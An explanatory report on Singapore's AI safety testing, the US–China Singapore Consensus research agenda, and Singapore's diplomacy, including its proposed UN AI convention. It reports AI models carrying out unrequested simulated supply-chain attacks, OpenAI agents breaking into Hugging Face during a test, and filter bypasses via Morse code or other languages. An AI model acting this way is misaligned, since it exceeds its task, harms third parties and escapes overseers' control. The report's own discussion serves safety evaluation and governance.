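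### Tests with Korea and other partners

Singapore's institute has also run smaller tests with individual partners. It worked with South Korea to test whether agents leaked data during 12 realistic office and customer service tasks. The agents sometimes completed a task correctly while mishandling the data, according to the summary that accompanies Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*. This shows that the problem exists, but 12 tasks are too few to estimate how common it is.

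The work with Japan on translated benchmarks, and with Canada on whether AI judges are consistent across languages, deals with the weaknesses that the third exercise exposed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says it also studies emotional dependence on AI and people's tendency to let it do their thinking.

The 2026 red-teaming challenge followed a late-2024 challenge on cultural stereotypes. The institute describes its challenges partly as a way to share knowledge and build testing skills in the region. They bring in people who know what is offensive in Vietnamese or Malay, which a team in London might not know. But volunteers who try to make a chatbot say something offensive do not learn whether it could help someone attack a power grid or culture a virus, and no responsible organiser would ask a crowd to test for that.

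### What a dangerous-capability test needs

Singapore's tests and the UK's frontier assessments treat refusals differently. When an agent refused to find a fake passport, Singapore's testers recorded a pass. But a refusal doesn't show whether a model could run a cyberattack, because the model may be able to do it and a user may find a way past the safeguard. Frontier testers therefore try to remove the safeguards first.

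Testers need the developer's help to check a model for dangerous capabilities. The filters that block dangerous requests run on the developer's computers, and only the developer can switch them off. Testers also need the model before its release, or a bad result will come too late to delay the release. In 2023 leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give governments early access for safety evaluations, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*.

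A 2026 result from the UK institute shows what such access can reveal. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulation before release, with the company's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its victims were outside the task the testers had set. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). A test of the public version, with its filters on, might have missed this behaviour.

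The UK institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One of them takes 32 steps, which makes it a much harder test than a short puzzle. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step and no second tries would finish all 32 about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish about 52% of the time. Real agents can retry, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest improvement in reliability could turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that often does, while barely changing its scores on short puzzles.

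Testing for biological and chemical risks requires different specialists. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, a tester must know which steps are difficult in a laboratory and which mistakes would ruin the work. The UK institute employs such specialists. Singapore's institute has two areas of technical testing, one on languages and cultures and the other on agents, and neither covers biology or chemistry.

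| | Singapore's institute | The UK's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models | Early access to some unreleased models, at times with safeguards switched off |
| Staff | No headcount in its public description | More than 100 technical staff |
| Budget | About US$7 million a year, shared with other research | About £50 million a year in 2024 |
| Computing power | One run per task in the third joint exercise | Ten attempts per task in the same exercise, run with partners |
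| Secure facilities | Its host centre offers a sandbox for data-sharing experiments | Simulated networks for long cyberattacks |
| Published results | Mostly lessons about method, from models it does not name | Success rates for named frontier models |

The row on computing power is only a rough guide to what each team could afford, since it shows what the team chose to run. The secure facilities may matter more than they appear to. Even OpenAI lost control of a test in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a developer will want strong evidence of good security before it lets a small foreign institute run its model without safeguards.

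### What the Microsoft agreement grants

On 12 June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding on research, information sharing and policy, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*. They will develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, with attention to agents and to languages other than English. With the institute, they will also explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get responsible access to frontier models, and expect to publish a white paper on the question.

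The white paper will cover the needs of government agencies and infrastructure operators, and what companies that supply models should consider. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that Microsoft promised the institute an unreleased model. Lee reported that IMDA acknowledged Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but customers normally get the released versions with safeguards on. Lee also reported that Microsoft has similar agreements with the British and American institutes, so Singapore's deal is not unusual.

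The planned paper may also be about a different kind of access. IMDA praised Anthropic for giving Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of firms before anyone else, saying that early access lets trusted partners strengthen their defences. A telephone company can use the model to find and repair holes in its own network without having the safeguards removed or being able to measure the model's limits. An agreement could therefore help Singapore's infrastructure operators without giving its testers anything new.

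### What the Anthropic agreement grants

The memorandum that Anthropic signed with MDDI on 14 October 2026 is closer to what the institute needs, because Anthropic builds frontier models. According to The Straits Times, the company, in which Singapore's sovereign wealth fund has invested, pledged technical exchanges with the government to evaluate Anthropic's models for safety and security. The agreement also covers capability building and responsible adoption. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the signing that when the company trains a new model "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are".

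A technical exchange could mean anything from a presentation to a joint test. Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models, but Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy said any organisation could apply to a programme for testing its own cybersecurity with the latest released models. The programme is useful to a bank's security team, but it gives the institute no special access.

Australia's agreement with Anthropic, as published by the Australian Government, also refers to "technical exchanges" and names Australia's AI Safety Institute among the participants. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to share its findings on new capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations, and likens this to the company's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes.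 Singapore's agreement is probably meant to lead to similar cooperation. If joint evaluations follow, the best sign of progress would be a published result for a named model that states which safeguards were on.

MDDI has also signed a memorandum with OpenAI and expanded its partnership with Google, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment*, which presents both as ways to use AI for the public good. The Google partnership is meant to help solve social problems, train workers and build a secure AI ecosystem. These aims don't require Google to let Singapore test its models.

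Singapore may learn faster by working with the UK institute. MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* describes a November 2024 cooperation agreement that follows the network's aim of aligning research, standards and testing. Singapore could send a few researchers to work on British assessments. Developers would still have to approve them, but that is a smaller request than asking a company to trust a new testing site.

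### The case for a speciality

Singapore may not need to copy the UK's institute. According to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, called on every country to build a minimum of safety infrastructure and cited Singapore's institute as a model. Most countries could not afford an institute like Britain's, so a smaller one that tests how AI behaves in local languages and products is a more realistic example for them.

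There is a good economic argument for focusing on multilingual and product testing. With a few million dollars a year, an institute could probably produce only a much weaker version of the cyber and biological testing Britain already does. Few others have tested whether an agent leaks bank details in Telugu. Singapore also has experience of testing finished products, such as the airport and hospital systems in its assurance pilot, and many people will encounter AI through products like these. The institute advised on the October 2026 kit for testing agents, so its research can quickly reach companies.

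Multilingual testing can also contribute to frontier safety. Suppose a developer's filter blocks requests for malicious code in English but lets them through in Kiswahili. Tests on a cyber range would show that the model can write the code, but only a test in Kiswahili would show that a criminal can obtain it. A full assessment needs both, and the Kiswahili test requires native speakers and translated tools as well as computing power.

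The third joint exercise only partly supports this argument. English safeguards were slightly stronger overall, but this held for Model A and not for Model B, and in some categories English did worse. The evidence is better for grading, since the AI judges did badly in several languages and human graders had to correct them. Even there, Singapore depended on partners such as Canada for Farsi and France for French. It mainly contributed the organisation, software and instructions that let teams from seven countries grade in the same way.

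Frontier developers would have reason to want that service, because they cannot easily find graders in so many languages themselves. But the results would be most useful before a model's release, when the developer could still fix a filter that fails in Hindi. Neither of Singapore's 2026 memoranda, as the press has described them, gives its institute access to models before release.

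## What did American and Chinese researchers agree on in Singapore?

American and Chinese researchers agreed in Singapore on a list of AI safety problems that need more research. They did not fully agree on which problems should come first, and they did not try to agree on limits for AI systems or on who should enforce them. They drew up the list at a meeting in April 2025 and revised it at another in May 2026. Each meeting produced a report titled the Singapore Consensus. The reports are not binding, but they cover how to test a model without being able to copy it and how to prove a claim to a rival who does not trust you. Any international inspection of AI would have to solve both problems.

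### From 170 questions to a consensus

The first meeting in the series, the Singapore Conference on AI, covered more than safety. From 4 to 6 December 2023, 42 delegates met to choose the most important questions about using AI for the global good, according to the Singapore Ministry of Communications and Information's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023). The delegates included professors from MIT, Stanford and Peking University, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, and people from the Beijing Academy of AI.

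The government designed the event with the Topos Institute, a research organisation, so that disagreements would come out early. Delegates wrote down the assumptions behind each question before wording it, then described what progress on it would look like. They started with 170 questions and used indicative votes to cut them to 12, according to Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024). Some disagreements remained in the wording. The question on catastrophic risks, for example, includes a note that opinions differ on how severe, likely and urgent they are. Singapore Ministry of Communications and Information's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) carries a disclaimer that the questions do not necessarily represent any delegate's views.

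IMDA organised the next meeting, the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, with support from its parent ministry. The one-day meeting on 26 April 2025 dealt only with safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. Two months earlier, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration at an AI summit in Paris, Euronews (2025) reported. The researchers in Singapore had an easier task because they did not have to commit any government to anything.

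A committee of eight wrote a first draft before the meeting. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs, and on research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, NIST and others. Participants then commented in writing and in person (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). The final report came out on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. It was quick largely because the draft summarised existing research agendas, so participants did more editing than negotiating.

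Three organisations later held a workshop in Singapore, with IMDA's support, on what the 2025 list had missed, according to Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. One of the three, the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, then took a larger part in the second Exchange, on 18 and 19 May 2026. Two of its staff were among the seven writing coordinators for the new report, whereas no writing coordinator in 2025 came from a Chinese organisation.

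The drafters mostly kept to points of broad consensus, and they excluded AI policy altogether. When a disputed subject was too important to omit, they described the dispute. The 2025 report says that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI within several years, while others consider it likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. It identifies urgent research within each policy area, such as cyberattacks or child safety, but despite its title it does not rank the areas.

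### What the 2025 report covers

The 2025 report divides safety research into three areas, which roughly follow the life of an AI system.

| Area | Main question | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How much harm could the system do, and how likely is it? | Tests for dangerous capabilities; field trials; more precise ways of measuring risk |
| Development | How can developers build a system that does what people intend? | Defining the intended behaviour; resisting attacks; checking the finished system |
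| Control | How can people watch the system after its release and step in? | Monitoring individual systems; tracking AI across the economy; preparing society for failures |

For anyone who wants to run tests, the most useful point of agreement is that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Song and colleagues state this in a report with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One of their examples is a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. A treaty inspector who found nothing would be equally unable to rule out a harmful capability.

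Song and colleagues also explain why rivals might cooperate. They use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that a developer would gain from sharing, even with competitors. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share safety information because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Similarly, a country that discovered that a new model could help criminals might benefit from warning others.

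The argument does not extend to the knowledge that testers most need. Song and colleagues warn that methods for drawing out more of a model's dangerous capabilities, rather than simply testing for them, could be too sensitive to share. But a dangerous-capability evaluation is only as good as the tester's ability to draw out those capabilities. An American laboratory that found a way to make models write better cyberattacks would have good reason to keep it from a Chinese laboratory, and perhaps from a Singaporean one.

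### What changed in 2026

The 2026 report makes societal resilience, previously part of the control area, a fourth area because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This area covers tracking how AI spreads, responding to incidents and building infrastructure for agents, such as a way to tell which agent did what. Bengio and colleagues want companies and countries to share reports of serious incidents, much as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Prime Minister Wong proposed an international pilot of such sharing three months after the report was published. The idea was already circulating elsewhere, so the report may not have prompted him.

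Chinese companies such as Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, which lets anyone download and modify them, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and say that users can remove open models' safeguards. But they also say that open models spread power more widely and help safety researchers. They treat the risks as a shared problem and do not recommend a ban. This is a reasonable summary of the evidence, in wording that people from both sets of companies could accept.

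The report also discusses models that developers use internally before release, including to help build and check other models. Outsiders know little about this work. Bengio and colleagues say it could be a barrier to international agreements. A treaty that covered only released models could miss the most capable ones.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

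| Stage | Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | The agent gets only the access its task requires |
| Design | Traceable identity | Each agent has its own identifier, and records show who delegated work to it |
| Design | Auditability | The company keeps logs that nobody can secretly alter |
| Testing | Validated deployment | The company tests the agent and releases it in phases |
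| Testing | Adversarial resilience | Testers attack the agent, its tools and the components it depends on |
| Testing | Multi-agent stability | Testers check how errors spread from one agent to another |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | The company compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline and contains it if it drifts |
| Operation | Interruptibility | People can stop the agent, and it cannot disable the switch |
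| Operation | Legibility | People can follow how the agent reached its decisions |
| Operation | Human oversight | People supervise the agent and can step in |

Several of these principles resemble IMDA's earlier advice on agents, which is one of the companion report's sources. The drafters compared rules and guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union with developers' practices, and counted it as a sign of convergence when several sources had independently adopted or recommended the same principle. This is better evidence of agreement than a list of names, because the Chinese and American bodies wrote their documents for their own purposes. The drafters still call their findings exploratory, and say there is less convergence on agents than in more established areas of AI risk. They consider the principles on multi-agent systems among the least mature.

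### Testing and proof between rivals

Both reports address how an outsider can test a model safely. The developer fears that the tester, or someone who hacks the tester, will steal the model. The tester fears that the developer will learn the questions and train the model to pass. The ideal solution in both reports is a "double-blind" test, in which the tester cannot directly access the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the developer cannot find out exactly which tests the tester ran.

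If this worked, a laboratory in Singapore could in principle test an American and a Chinese model with the same questions, without either developer seeing the questions or the laboratory being able to copy either model. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such infrastructure was known to be possible, but that work remained on deciding how much access each test needs and on building an efficient system. Although researchers agreed on these problems, they made little progress over the next year, and the 2026 report lists almost the same ones. It adds that academics now firmly agree that deeper access allows better scrutiny, but that there is a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place.

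The 2026 report goes further on proving compliance. It describes hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are tools built into computer chips that can attest to "who is running what, where, and how much". If two countries agreed to declare every training run above a certain size, the chips could produce a signed record of how much computing each run used, and an inspector could check it without seeing the model. Bengio and colleagues say these mechanisms, if successfully implemented, would let countries verify safety agreements across borders without exposing intellectual property.

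The reports make the claim conditional on trusted hardware, which may be the hardest part for rivals. American companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI, so a Chinese official would have to believe that the chip reports only what the treaty requires. An American official would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. The reports present the mechanisms as a subject for research, not a working system. Elsewhere, they usually use "verification" to mean checking that an AI system meets its specification, which is much closer to product testing than to inspecting a suspicious rival.

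### Who took part

Both reports list their contributors and state that the views are the contributors' own, not necessarily those of their employers. Neither report is a signed agreement between states, but the lists show which employers had staff willing to be named.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with participants | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members at organisations based in the US | 3 of 8 | 4 of 14 |
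| Committee members at organisations based in China | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| American-owned developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Large Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| Research institutes of a Chinese ministry | None | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
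| US federal agencies | None | None |

Chinese participation grew a great deal between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI. The 2026 report also has contributors from four of China's largest technology companies, some of which build the models it is about. Of the 94 people in its main list of contributors, 14 work for Chinese companies or institutions.

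Two of the 14 work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and are the closest thing to Chinese officials on either list. They took part as individuals, so their names do not show that Beijing endorsed the text. But people in such jobs would be unlikely to appear in a foreign government's publication if their superiors objected, so their presence is modest evidence that the Chinese government was content for the discussion to happen.

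Neither list of contributors includes anyone from a US federal agency. The only American public official listed is a member of New York City's technology office, in 2025. The AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea are represented, as is the EU's AI Office, and an Indian ministry joined in 2026. An American official could have attended without being named. A State Department official spoke at a standards workshop in Singapore in April 2026, so the absence is not a general refusal to work with Singapore. But the United States also stayed out of the third joint test that Singapore's institute helped to lead. An effort to turn the Consensus into an agreement between governments would start without visible support from the US government.

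The American side therefore consists mostly of companies, universities and non-profits. Their staff can endorse secure testing, but cannot on their own give a foreign laboratory access to a model.

### How much the agreement is worth

Parties give up little by agreeing that a subject needs more research. Bengio and colleagues more or less concede this, saying that agreeing on research and sharing much of what is learned often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". Researchers also benefit from saying that their field needs more money. The agreement would have been harder to reach if it had included a limit on training runs or a right of inspection.

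Some parts were difficult for contributors to endorse. The 2026 report says that market incentives alone failed to prevent some recent incidents that researchers had known for years how to mitigate, and its contributors include staff of companies in that market. It also says that a race between global powers to develop AI is not in the interest of any country's people. That is an awkward position for an employee of a leading American or Chinese developer to take, although the disclaimer about personal views makes it easier.

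The organisers wanted to spur international research collaboration, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. There is little public evidence that they have done so. Teo told the 2026 meeting that she was encouraged by offers to fund research projects the Consensus had prioritised, but she did not name the funders or the amounts. The 2026 report lists no joint project that grew out of the first one. It says that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety work, the problem the first Exchange was supposed to address.

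There is some evidence of influence on policy discussions. Four members of the UN's advisory body on AI attended the 2023 conference and used its report at a meeting in New York later that week. In 2026 the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the Exchange with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But much of the promotion has come from Singapore. IMDA officials wrote *Strengthening global AI safety* for the OECD's AI website, and Teo cited the Consensus in September 2026 as an example of Singapore's international work.

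The clearest lasting result is a group of American and Chinese researchers who wrote a long technical text together, then rewrote it a year later with more Chinese companies. They also cite each other's evidence. On whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help, the 2026 report relies on experiments by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, and by a team that included Pan Xudong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who also contributed to the report. If the two governments ever wanted experts to design a joint test, they could call on people who already share definitions and have argued over the same draft.

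The governments have not adopted the researchers' view of the race. On 14 September 2026, two months after the report came out, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, saying China might overtake the United States, The Straits Times reported. China's foreign ministry also opposed the proposals, warning against "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition", though it called for countries to cooperate on AI governance. Official talks between the two governments are separate, and the Consensus does not oblige either government to raise its findings there.

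## What does Singapore's record as a host and organiser of small states show?

Singapore is good at bringing rival governments together and at steering negotiations among many states. It has much less experience judging whether another government is telling the truth. In September 2026 it tried to apply its diplomatic experience to AI by asking the United Nations to explore a treaty on AI safeguards.

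### Meetings between rivals

Singapore's best-known meetings and its standing bodies differ in how long they last and who does the work, but the Singapore government has not decided the substance in any of them.

| Event or body | What Singapore supplied | Who settled the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Xi–Ma meeting, 2015 | Venue and security | The leaders of China and Taiwan |
| Trump–Kim summit, 2018 | Venue, security and money | The United States and North Korea |
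| Shangri-La Dialogue, since 2002 | Venue, security and official support | Visiting ministers, on a programme set by a London think tank |
| INTERPOL's innovation complex, since 2015 | A building and host-country support | INTERPOL's staff and its members' police forces |
| ReCAAP anti-piracy centre, since 2006 | A home and part of the funding | International staff, under a council of member states |

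In Singapore on 7 November 2015, Xi Jinping of China and Ma Ying-jeou of Taiwan held the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949. Neither government recognises the other, so they needed a place where neither man would be the other's guest. Singapore has diplomatic relations with Beijing and close unofficial ties with Taipei, and its army has trained in Taiwan since the 1970s. It had also hosted semi-official talks between the two sides in 1993, and Xi was already due there on a state visit.

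The two leaders called each other "Mr" to avoid using official titles, and they signed no agreements. Their officials opened a hotline the following month. Beijing stopped using it in 2016, after Taiwan elected a president who would not accept Beijing's formula on one China.

The summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un on 12 June 2018 did produce a signed statement. Singapore again had relations with both sides, hosted a North Korean embassy and could guarantee tight security at short notice. It spent about S$16 million on the summit. In the statement, Kim committed to work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", but the two sides did not define the phrase, set a timetable or provide for inspectors. North Korea returned 55 boxes of remains of soldiers from the Korean War. The next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, collapsed over how much sanctions relief North Korea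 should get for closing one nuclear site.

Blaming Singapore for either result would be unfair, because nobody had asked it to draft or enforce anything. But the Trump–Kim summit is a warning for AI diplomacy that two leaders can sign a promise nobody can check, even at a well-hosted meeting.

The Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defence ministers and military officers, has lasted much longer. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London, organises it with the Singapore government's support. Much of its value lies in private meetings. A regular gathering makes it easier for rivals to talk, but does little if they don't want to. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a formal meeting there with his American counterpart. In 2024 the two countries' defence ministers met and agreed to resume telephone talks between regional commanders. In 2025 China's minister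 did not attend.

### Two standing bodies

INTERPOL is based in Lyon, but it opened its Global Complex for Innovation in Singapore in 2015. Staff there work on cybercrime, train police officers and help run INTERPOL's round-the-clock coordination between national forces. They can share intelligence and help with digital forensics, but they cannot arrest anyone, and national courts decide who is guilty. The complex shows that foreign governments will let officials based in Singapore handle sensitive police information. However, those governments trust INTERPOL's rules as well as the host, and police forces usually want the same criminals caught.

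The ReCAAP Information Sharing Centre is a closer precedent for AI. ReCAAP is a regional agreement against piracy and armed robbery at sea. Japan proposed it, and it took effect in 2006. The centre opened in Singapore that November. The agreement now has about 20 member states, including the United States and some European countries.

When robbers board a ship, the crew alerts the authorities of the nearest coastal state. Each member has a "focal point", often its coastguard or port authority, which manages the response and reports to the centre. The centre's staff then put the incident in one of four categories, based on how violent it was and what the robbers took, and send the report to the other members and to shipping companies. Over time, they can see whether attacks are rising in a particular strait and warn ships.

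Prime Minister Wong's proposal for sharing AI incidents has a similar structure. In CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, he suggested starting with common incident categories and an agreed list of information to share, then working out how to exchange it securely. He compared this with aviation, but ReCAAP may be a more practical model for a small group of countries, since it started with only part of a region and is already based in Singapore.

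ReCAAP's international staff in Singapore routinely sort reports by severity. This takes judgement, but it is fairly easy because the members do not usually suspect each other of committing the robberies. Indonesia and Malaysia, which share the Straits of Malacca and Singapore with the host, stayed out of ReCAAP, partly over sovereignty. An AI incident centre without the United States and China would have a similar and probably worse gap, because most frontier developers are in those two countries.

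Under-reporting would also be a problem. Shipowners sometimes keep quiet about a robbery to avoid delays and higher insurance premiums, and an AI developer might keep quiet to protect its share price. Wong's answer is to collect reports from users too. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he said governments and businesses using frontier models encounter near misses that may not trigger existing reporting rules. A bank whose agent nearly paid the wrong account could report it without waiting for the model's maker. But the bank could not report what happens inside a developer's laboratory, where the breach of Hugging Face began.

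### The Forum of Small States

In 1992 Singapore set up the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN that was originally for countries with fewer than ten million people. It has grown to more than 100 members, over half of the UN's membership. Its members discuss common problems and meet senior officials and candidates for UN posts. They do not negotiate as a bloc, which makes it easy for countries with very different politics to belong.

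The Forum matters because every country has one vote in the General Assembly. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister since 2015, opened his national statement, *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System* (Balakrishnan, 2023), by congratulating a fellow member on becoming the Assembly's president. He regards the UN as "the only game in town" for small states because all 193 members can deal with one another there, according to *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* (Baharudin, 2025).

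Singapore later added a digital arm, Digital FOSS, where officials compare their experience of digital policy. IMDA and Rwanda's ICT ministry wrote the AI Playbook for Small States with help from Digital FOSS members, and launched it in New York in September 2024. The playbook gathers small countries' experience of writing an AI strategy, training people, building public trust and preparing society for the effects of AI. It also deals with shortages that affect large countries less, such as those of specialists, money and local data.

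The Playbook suits its audience. A ministry with three people working on AI can learn more from how Rwanda trained its officials than from a long American framework written for large companies. But the Playbook is a collection of advice, and there is little evidence that any government has changed a policy because of it. It also offers small states little help with testing a frontier model or bargaining with a developer.

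The partnership with Rwanda may prove more useful than the document. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs the AI for Good Global Commission, a new body of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Josephine Teo spoke at the session in Geneva in July that introduced the commission, where the head of the ITU asked what it could learn from Singapore (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Response*). Two months later, Balakrishnan named the commission as one of the bodies that AI cooperation could build on.

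### Singaporeans in the chair

Singaporeans have also chaired some of the UN's hardest negotiations. A chair decides the order of business, talks privately to each side and writes compromise texts. The chair must judge what states will accept, which is a different skill from judging whether they have kept their commitments.

Tommy Koh became president of the UN conference on the law of the sea, which had begun in 1973, after his predecessor died in office and left the post vacant in 1981. States negotiated its subjects as a package, so a country that disliked the rules on fishing might accept them in return for freedom of navigation. In 1982 they adopted the treaty by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, mainly because of its rules on deep-seabed mining, and has not ratified it, even though states rewrote those rules in 1994. China ratified the treaty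 but rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

Singapore benefits directly from the treaty because its economy depends on ships passing freely through narrow straits. It has publicly defended free passage even when large powers were involved. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reported that, during the war in the Persian Gulf, Balakrishnan told the UN that passage through such straits is "not a privilege subject to fees and tolls". Singapore also works on maritime law with Fiji, Jamaica and Malta in an informal group called the Oceans Four, according to The Straits Times' *Edwin Tong warns of new maritime tech risks*.

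Rena Lee, another Singaporean diplomat, presided over the conference that wrote the agreement on protecting marine life in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control. The conference began in 2018 and agreed on a text in March 2023. The agreement took effect in January 2026. Singapore has since nominated Lee for the International Court of Justice, the first time it has nominated one of its own citizens to the court.

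Burhan Gafoor's work on cyber security is the most relevant to AI. He chaired the UN's open-ended working group on the subject from 2021 to 2025, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker*. Every UN member could take part, and the group worked by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia could each have blocked its reports. It still agreed on reports throughout the war in Ukraine. It also set up a directory of national contacts, so that a government that suspects a cyberattack from another country's territory knows whom to call. In July 2025 it agreed on a permanent successor.

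To reach consensus, the group kept its norms voluntary. It created no body to decide who had carried out a cyberattack, although governments usually disagree most about that question. A Singaporean chair could probably get a similar result on AI, with shared terms, a contact list and a promise to keep meeting. Governments could use all of these in an emergency, but not to find out whether a country had secretly trained a forbidden model.

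### The proposal for a UN convention

Until 2026 Singapore mostly supported AI discussions that others had started. At the UN in September 2024, Balakrishnan welcomed the Global Digital Compact (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *National Statement at the Summit of the Future in New York*, 2024), in which governments promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. A year later, Teo welcomed the start of the dialogue (*Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo*, 2025). The same week, Singapore told the Security Council that AI's effect on security was a matter for both the Council and the General Assembly, and listed the military AI talks and ASEAN initiatives it supported (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

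Balakrishnan went further in his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He wanted countries to consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", among other options. He named three dangers: people losing control of autonomous systems, criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and economic, social and political upheaval. He did not propose a pause, saying it was too late to call for a halt with the superpowers competing and companies expecting huge profits.

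A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on general aims and regular meetings, and leave stricter duties to later agreements called protocols. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, rich countries accepted no binding limits on their emissions. Those came with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which the United States never ratified. States moved faster on ozone, agreeing on a framework in 1985 and on binding cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals two years later.

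An AI convention could start with a duty to share reports of serious incidents and to send experts to an annual meeting. A later protocol might require independent testing of any model above a stated capability. This order suits AI because governments disagree about it and could join before settling the hardest question. An obvious objection is that it would be too slow, since frontier models change every few months and even the ozone timetable would span several generations of them. It also helped the ozone negotiators that the few companies making the chemicals could see substitutes coming, whereas AI developers have no substitute for frontier models that they could sell instead.

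Balakrishnan also said the world may need an international AI institution that performs some of the functions of the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The two do very different jobs. ITU members agree on technical standards so that, for example, telephone networks in different countries can connect. They mostly follow the standards because a network that can't connect to others is much less useful. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and some states have strong reasons to deceive them.

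The press accounts do not make clear how much of the IAEA's role he had in mind. The Straits Times quoted him on institutions that set "common technical standards", while CNA mentioned the IAEA's verification work. Singapore already contributes to AI standards, so an institution like the ITU would be a natural next step. An institution like the IAEA would need the power to enter laboratories and examine models, which no state has yet offered to grant.

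He was clearer about the rules he wanted, which included rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when a system misbehaves. He compared this to driving a fast car, which needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine, and traffic lights that everyone understands in the same way. The day before, though, Balakrishnan had said in a discussion at the Asia Society in New York that anyone who claims absolute control of an AI's kill switch "is fooling you", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). If he is right, a treaty would have to fund the development of reliable ways to stop AI systems as well as require them.

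Balakrishnan argued for using the UN mainly because it is the only top-level institution to which every country belongs. He said any durable arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, not just those with the best models or the most money. Singapore founded the Forum of Small States, so this position is unsurprising. It is also fair, since an AI-designed disease would not stay in the country that built the model. But an institution in which every state has an equal say can appeal least to the states whose models it needs to examine.

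He seemed aware of this problem. In the same speech he called for "a more flexible coalition of states" that could move forward and let others join later, and he cited a Pacific trade pact, the CPTPP. Singapore knows this method well, because the pact grew out of a small agreement it signed with Brunei, Chile and New Zealand in 2005. The United States joined the negotiations for the larger pact but withdrew in 2017, and the others went ahead without it. Countries can still trade profitably without the United States, but a safety agreement that leaves out most of the frontier developers would fail to achieve much of its purpose.

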